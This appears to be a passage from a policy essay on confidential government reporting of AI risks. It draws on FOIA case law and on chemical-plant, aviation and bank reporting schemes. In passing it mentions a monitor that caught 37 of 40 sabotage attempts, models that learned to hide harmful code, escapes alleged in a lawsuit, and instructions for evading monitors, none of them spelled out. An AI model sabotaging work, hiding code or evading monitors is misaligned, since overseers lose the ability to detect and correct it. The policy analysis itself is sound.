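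The agency that receives a report may have its own reasons to keep it secret. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so a secret weakness in widely used encryption could be valuable to it. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Nothing public suggests that the NSA tried to exploit these findings, and VandeHei reported that the agency issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. The companies gave the findings to the NSA partly because few others could understand them. VandeHei described it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with a sudden encryption crisis.

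Early notice also gave the insiders an advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years' time, and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. A hospital or small bank that first heard of the problem on December 2 has had less time to plan and doesn't know which of its systems to replace first.

### Whether the public can obtain what companies share

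Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the agency can refuse if one of the law's nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information obtained from a person", and a company counts as a person.

For decades, the test for whether a company's information was confidential depended on whether the company had been required to submit it. In 1974, in *National Parks v. Morton*, a federal appeals court in Washington held that information was confidential if its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. In 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the same court adopted an easier test for volunteered information, which was confidential if the company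 wouldn't customarily release it to the public. The case concerned safety reports that a nuclear industry body gave the regulator on condition that it keep them private. The judges reasoned that companies would stop volunteering reports if agencies published them.

The Supreme Court removed most of this distinction in June 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked for the amount of food-stamp money that each shop in the country received. By six votes to three, the Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, because those words don't appear in the law. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing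 for the minority, would have required some genuine harm to the owner.

Suppose a federal agency holds the result from the earlier sabotage example, in which a company's monitor caught 37 of 40 attempts.

| How the agency got the number | Main test under Exemption 4 before 2019 | Main test now |
|---|---|---|
| The company had to report it | Would release probably cause substantial competitive harm, or make such information harder to obtain? | Does the company keep it private, and did the agency promise privacy? |
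| The company volunteered it | Would the company customarily keep it from the public? | Does the company keep it private, and did the agency promise privacy? |
| The agency's own testers measured it | Would it reveal information the company had supplied? | Would it reveal information the company had supplied? |

The last row matters most for CAISI. A result that federal testers produce themselves doesn't obviously come "from a person", so an agency may find it harder to withhold under Exemption 4 than a figure the company sent. The agency would need to show that the result would reveal something the company had supplied in confidence, or use another exemption. A journalist could also challenge the withholding of the company's own figure, arguing that the company doesn't customarily keep such counts private if it regularly publishes them in its system cards.

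Congress had also restored part of the old harm test, though for requests made after the newspaper's. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency may use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. An agency therefore has to explain how releasing the number 37 would hurt the company commercially or financially, and embarrassment alone might not be enough.

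Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. Companies get firmer protection from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority. An agency must normally warn a company before releasing its information, and the company can then sue to stop the release. No FOIA exemption lets an agency withhold information from Congress.

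Other laws still protect companies that volunteer information. Under a 2002 act, information about the security of critical infrastructure is exempt from FOIA and state public-records laws if a company voluntarily gives it to the Department of Homeland Security and asks for protection. If the company acted in good faith, nobody can use the submission directly against it in a civil case without its written consent. The act comes close to the "safe harbour" that Kolt and colleagues proposed for AI developers, but it covers only some of what a risk assessment contains, and a developer that gave its assessment only to CAISI or the NSA wouldn't qualify.

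The NSA would probably not need to rely on *Argus Leader* to refuse a journalist's request for the companies' cryptography findings. It could classify the findings on national security grounds, and a 1959 law lets it withhold almost any information about its activities.

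## What chemical security, aviation and banking show about confidential reports

Confidential AI filings are too new and too secret to show whether they are candid, whether officials read them, or whether governments keep them safe. Three older American programs offer better evidence. From 2007 to 2023, chemical plants assessed how terrorists might attack them and sent the results to the government. Pilots and other aviation workers have reported mistakes and hazards to NASA since 1976, and banks have filed secret reports on suspicious transactions since 1996.

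| | Chemical plants | Aviation | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they send | Vulnerability assessments and security plans | Accounts of hazards, near misses and mistakes | Reports of transactions that may involve crime |
| When | On joining the programme, with a new chemical survey every two or three years | At any time, but within 10 days to avoid a penalty | Usually within 30 days of noticing the transaction |
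| Who may read it | Authorised people with a need to know | NASA staff, and the public once NASA has removed names from the reports it publishes | The Treasury, financial regulators and investigators |
| What the authority may do | Reject the plan, inspect, fine or close the plant | Warn the industry, but generally not punish anyone because of a report | Investigate the people involved |

### Chemical plants: the filings and their readers

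The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them near people's homes. Any plant that held a threshold amount of any of 322 listed chemicals had to complete an online survey. About 37,000 had done so by 2015, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The department classed about 2,900 of them as high-risk.

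A high-risk plant then sent an assessment of its weak points and a plan for meeting 18 security standards, covering matters such as fences, cybersecurity and background checks. Before approving the plan, officials reviewed it and visited the plant. They returned later to check whether the company had followed the plan. They could order a plant to correct a violation. If it disobeyed, they could fine it up to $25,000 a day or shut it down.

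*Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, set out who could read these files in much more detail than the need-to-know clause that binds California's OES. It covered federal employees, contractors, lawyers, and state and local officials, and specified when each could have access. Readers also had to become authorised users, according to CISA, the cybersecurity agency that later ran the programme. The department could choose to require a background check. The protected material was exempt from public-records requests.

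Some people who needed the information didn't get it. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) describes interviews with 15 local emergency planning committees, whose areas contained 373 high-risk plants. Thirteen said they had no access to the programme's data in the online system meant to share it. Firefighters could therefore arrive at a burning plant without some of the information the federal government had about its chemicals.

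### Errors, backlogs and inspections

Plants with toxic chemicals had to report how far a poisonous cloud could travel and still cause serious injury or death. In 2015, GAO estimated that at least 44% of these plants had reported the wrong distance, and that at least 1,200 had reported too short a distance. One plant with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported 0.9 miles when the correct distance was at least 2.4 miles, so the area in danger was about seven times as large as its report implied.

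GAO didn't show that anyone had lied. Many companies already calculated a similar distance for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose rules let them count walls and drains that would contain a leak, but the security programme told them to leave these out. The department checked the distance only for plants it had already classed as high-risk, so understating the danger made a check less likely. The department began reviewing surveys more widely after introducing a new version in October 2016, and had rejected 1,956 of them by February 2018.

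Some companies hadn't filed at all. In 2013, the department compared its records with the EPA's and wrote to about 3,300 plants that seemed to be missing from its own. Of these, 1,056 turned out to be plants that should have filed a survey, and the department classed 24 as high-risk.

For years, officials received security plans much faster than they could review them. In 2013, GAO estimated that clearing the backlog of about 3,120 plans would take seven to nine years. According to CBS News, a congressional committee found that by June 2014 the department hadn't inspected 99% of the 4,011 plants it initially considered higher-risk for compliance. By 2015, officials had simplified their reviews, improved the forms and brought in inspectors to help. They were approving 80 to 100 plans a month, up from 30 to 40, and GAO cut its estimate for the remaining backlog to between nine and twelve months.

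Inspectors found problems that officials couldn't have found by reading the plans. Of the first 69 plants with completed inspection reports, 34 had missed a deadline for at least one promised security measure. According to GAO, another plant's plan listed a chain-link fence and an alarm on the cage that held the chemicals, but inspectors found neither.

By May 2018, the department had carried out 3,553 compliance inspections and issued only two orders to correct violations of a security plan. Officials credited the small number of orders to their practice of helping companies comply. They may be right, but GAO found that the department didn't measure how much its inspections reduced the plants' vulnerability, so the numbers of inspections and orders don't show how much safer the plants became.

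### The lapse and the break-in

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on July 28, 2023. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* explains that from then on the agency could no longer require companies to report their chemicals or follow their security plans. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) reports the agency's estimate that about 160 inspections and 9,000 checks for terrorist links went undone each month.

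The government still had the filings. On January 23, 2024, almost six months after the lapse, an intruder broke into the online system through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product.

CISA (2024) told companies in June that the intruder could have reached chemical surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans and workers' personal details that companies had submitted since 2007. The intruder had installed a tool for running commands on the device and used it several times over two days. Investigators found no sign that the intruder had copied any data or moved beyond the device. The files were encrypted, and the intruder could not reach the keys.

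The encryption and the separation between systems seem to have worked, so the incident is weaker evidence against government storage than a confirmed theft would be. But CISA took almost five months to send companies its letter, although The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes that the outlet had first reported the incident in March. A developer whose safeguards appeared in a stolen file would want to change them within days.

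An AI programme could end in a similar way. If Congress preempted SB 53, OES would stop receiving new summaries but would still have to protect any it had kept.

### Aviation: reports that can't easily be used for punishment

The aviation scheme grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

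The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and can punish them, started a reporting programme in April 1975. It soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to report more if another organisation protected their identities. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the reporter's name is on a separate strip of the form, which NASA stamps and returns as a receipt without keeping a copy. NASA also removes any other details that could identify the people involved. However, it passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names included.

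The FAA can't otherwise use a report to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it will waive the fine or licence suspension for someone who reported the event to NASA within 10 days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA hasn't found the person in violation during the previous five years. It doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and the FAA can still record that a violation occurred.

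NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports. In June 2025, Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* put the volume at 100,000 a year. *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from the charter-flight safety group ACSF, gave that year's average as 11,000 a month. An analyst screens each report. NASA has sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, or about one for every 280 reports.

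The effect on safety is harder to establish. NASA credits the reports with contributing to the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, and to the development of collision warning systems for pilots. But it acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the scheme prevented. People also choose what to report, so an increase in reports about one hazard may mean only that pilots have become more aware of it.

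Fear of being caught seems to encourage people to report. Michal Tamuz, who studies how organisations learn from near misses, found in 1987 that reports to NASA rose after the FAA introduced software that automatically detected aircraft flying too close together. The waiver of penalties for people who reported was more valuable to someone whose mistake the FAA might discover anyway.

Researchers have proposed copying parts of this system for AI. Bommasani and colleagues use it as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report incidents. Kris Shrishak argued in *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023) that AI needs a similar system for events that almost cause harm. Sean McGregor also used aviation as a model when he created the public AI Incident Database, but it relies on published accounts and so misses incidents that companies don't disclose.

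AI reports would be much harder to anonymize. NASA can hide which crew misread an instruction because there are thousands of flights. But only a few companies could have built an unreleased frontier model that broke into another company's systems, so a useful account of the event might identify the developer without naming it. Aviation reports also usually come from one person about one event, while an AI risk assessment is a company's judgement about its own product. A channel for individual engineers, in addition to the company's own filings, would be closer to the aviation system.

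### Banks: millions of secret reports

A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report and protects the bank from being sued for filing it. Banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

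Official audits only partly show how many of the reports are used. In a survey GAO published in 2020, about 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used reports filed under the bank secrecy laws in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This shows that many investigators find something useful in the database, but not what share of the reports they use. In 2024, GAO found that the Justice Department still lacked full statistics on the results.

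GAO has measured use more directly for the automatic reports on cash transactions above $10,000, and found that law enforcement agencies had looked at only about 5% of those filed between 2014 and 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018 and found that a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports led to a follow-up request from law enforcement. That probably understates how often the reports are used, because an investigator can read one without contacting the bank.

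The economist Előd Takáts has modelled why banks might file too many reports. If the fine for failing to report a crime is high, a bank has good reason to report anything slightly unusual, and officials then have trouble picking out the serious cases.

Confidential bank reports have also leaked. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists used more than 2,100 leaked reports to show that major banks had continued to move money for customers they had reported as suspicious. A senior FinCEN employee, Natalie Edwards, was later sentenced to six months in prison for giving suspicious activity reports to a BuzzFeed reporter. Edwards had authorised access, so better protection against outside hackers would not have prevented the leak.

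Bank reporting is a poor guide to whether AI companies will be candid, because banks mostly report on other people. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it reported a customer for trying to build a weapon, but it would have much more to lose by reporting a flaw in its own monitoring.

### Candour and outside checking

The aviation scheme supports the argument that confidentiality encourages candour, since people have voluntarily reported their own mistakes for 50 years. In GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, chemical industry representatives similarly said that long-standing contacts at CISA had let them discuss weaknesses candidly without fear of punishment. Many of those contacts have since left. GAO interviewed only an industry council, three trade associations and six companies, so their experience may not be typical.

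In both industries, however, people had more than confidentiality to reassure them. Pilots report to an agency that can't punish them, and the chemical companies knew and trusted particular officials. SB 53 keeps a developer's summary from the public but doesn't protect the company from penalties for what it reports. New York's DIGIT can forward a summary to the Attorney General, who enforces the law. AI companies may therefore be less candid than pilots, even if nobody outside government reads their reports.

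The case for outside checking is that a candid company can still be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can't fully understand their models' risks alone. Independent evaluation can involve thousands of people with different backgrounds whose income doesn't depend on the developer. If companies also had to publish verified results, they might compete to be safer.

The chemical programme shows that outsiders can check some claims in confidential reports without the reports being published. GAO found the wrong distances by recalculating the figures in a random sample of 475 confidential surveys. It then published the overall error rate without having to reveal which plants were vulnerable. GAO could redo the calculations only because each survey gave the type and amount of chemical as well as the company's answer. If a developer tells OES only that a risk is acceptable, an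 auditor has nothing to recalculate. The auditor can at least judge whether the developer's test supports that conclusion if the developer also reports that its monitor caught 37 of 40 sabotage attempts.

Inspection matters too, because an auditor who only read the plan would have believed the missing fence was there. The AI equivalent is to rerun the test on the real model, which the EU's AI Office has the power to do and OES does not. Even without rerunning tests, regularly auditing a random sample of filings would considerably improve the Californian system while reducing developers' confidentiality very little.

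### One store of secrets

A central authority can notice a danger that no single company would recognise as widespread. Before the 1974 crash, only one airline knew about the misleading instruction. If three AI developers privately reported that their models had learned to hide harmful code in the same way, an official who read all three reports could warn the rest of the industry. If each developer kept its own assessments, a break-in at a government office wouldn't expose them, but nobody could compare them across companies.

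The opposing argument is that each new filing makes the database a more attractive target for theft. The chemical database held 16 years of submissions from thousands of plants. An AI authority would hold far fewer, but a single submission might describe the defences around a model that a hostile government wanted to steal. The bank leak shows that limiting access to authorised staff isn't enough, and the chemical break-in shows that even a cybersecurity agency can fail to keep an intruder out of a sensitive system.

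Authorities can reduce the damage from a theft by keeping less information. In 2021, the FAA stated that nobody had breached the confidentiality of the aviation reporting system since NASA took it over. This is the government's own account, but it is plausible because NASA doesn't keep most reporters' names. An AI authority could similarly read the most dangerous details at the developer's offices and keep only the test results and its own conclusions.

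Deleting too much is also a problem, because officials need old results to tell whether risks are growing. When GAO asked for the chemical programme's past inspection and enforcement data for its 2026 audit, CISA no longer kept them in a form the auditors could readily review. For AI, it would make sense to keep the counts from each test for years but delete the instructions for evading a monitor once the developer had fixed the weakness.

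### Volume and attention

Supporters of broad reporting can point out that a report may be useful even if nobody reads it on arrival. An investigator can search the bank database years later and find that several banks reported the same person. After an accident, an old AI risk assessment could likewise help a prosecutor show what the developer knew and when, but by then it would be too late to prevent the accident.

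Reports can prevent harm only if somebody reads them in time. The chemical backlog shows how badly this can go when a law requires reports before the government has enough people to review them. Takáts argues that harsher penalties for failing to report could make the problem worse by filling the files with trivial cases.

So far, AI authorities have far fewer reports to review. If ten developers sent California a summary every quarter, OES would receive 40 a year, which one qualified person could read. The AI Office will probably also receive few Model Reports, though they are harder to check.

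A wider duty to report near misses would produce more reports, but not necessarily too many to handle. If ten developers each reported 80 such events a year (close to the number of escapes alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI), an authority would receive 800 reports, or about three every working day. NASA received 8,846 aviation reports in February 2026 and issued 36 alerts that month. It can handle that many because it employs specialists in every branch of aviation, who know which reports to take seriously.
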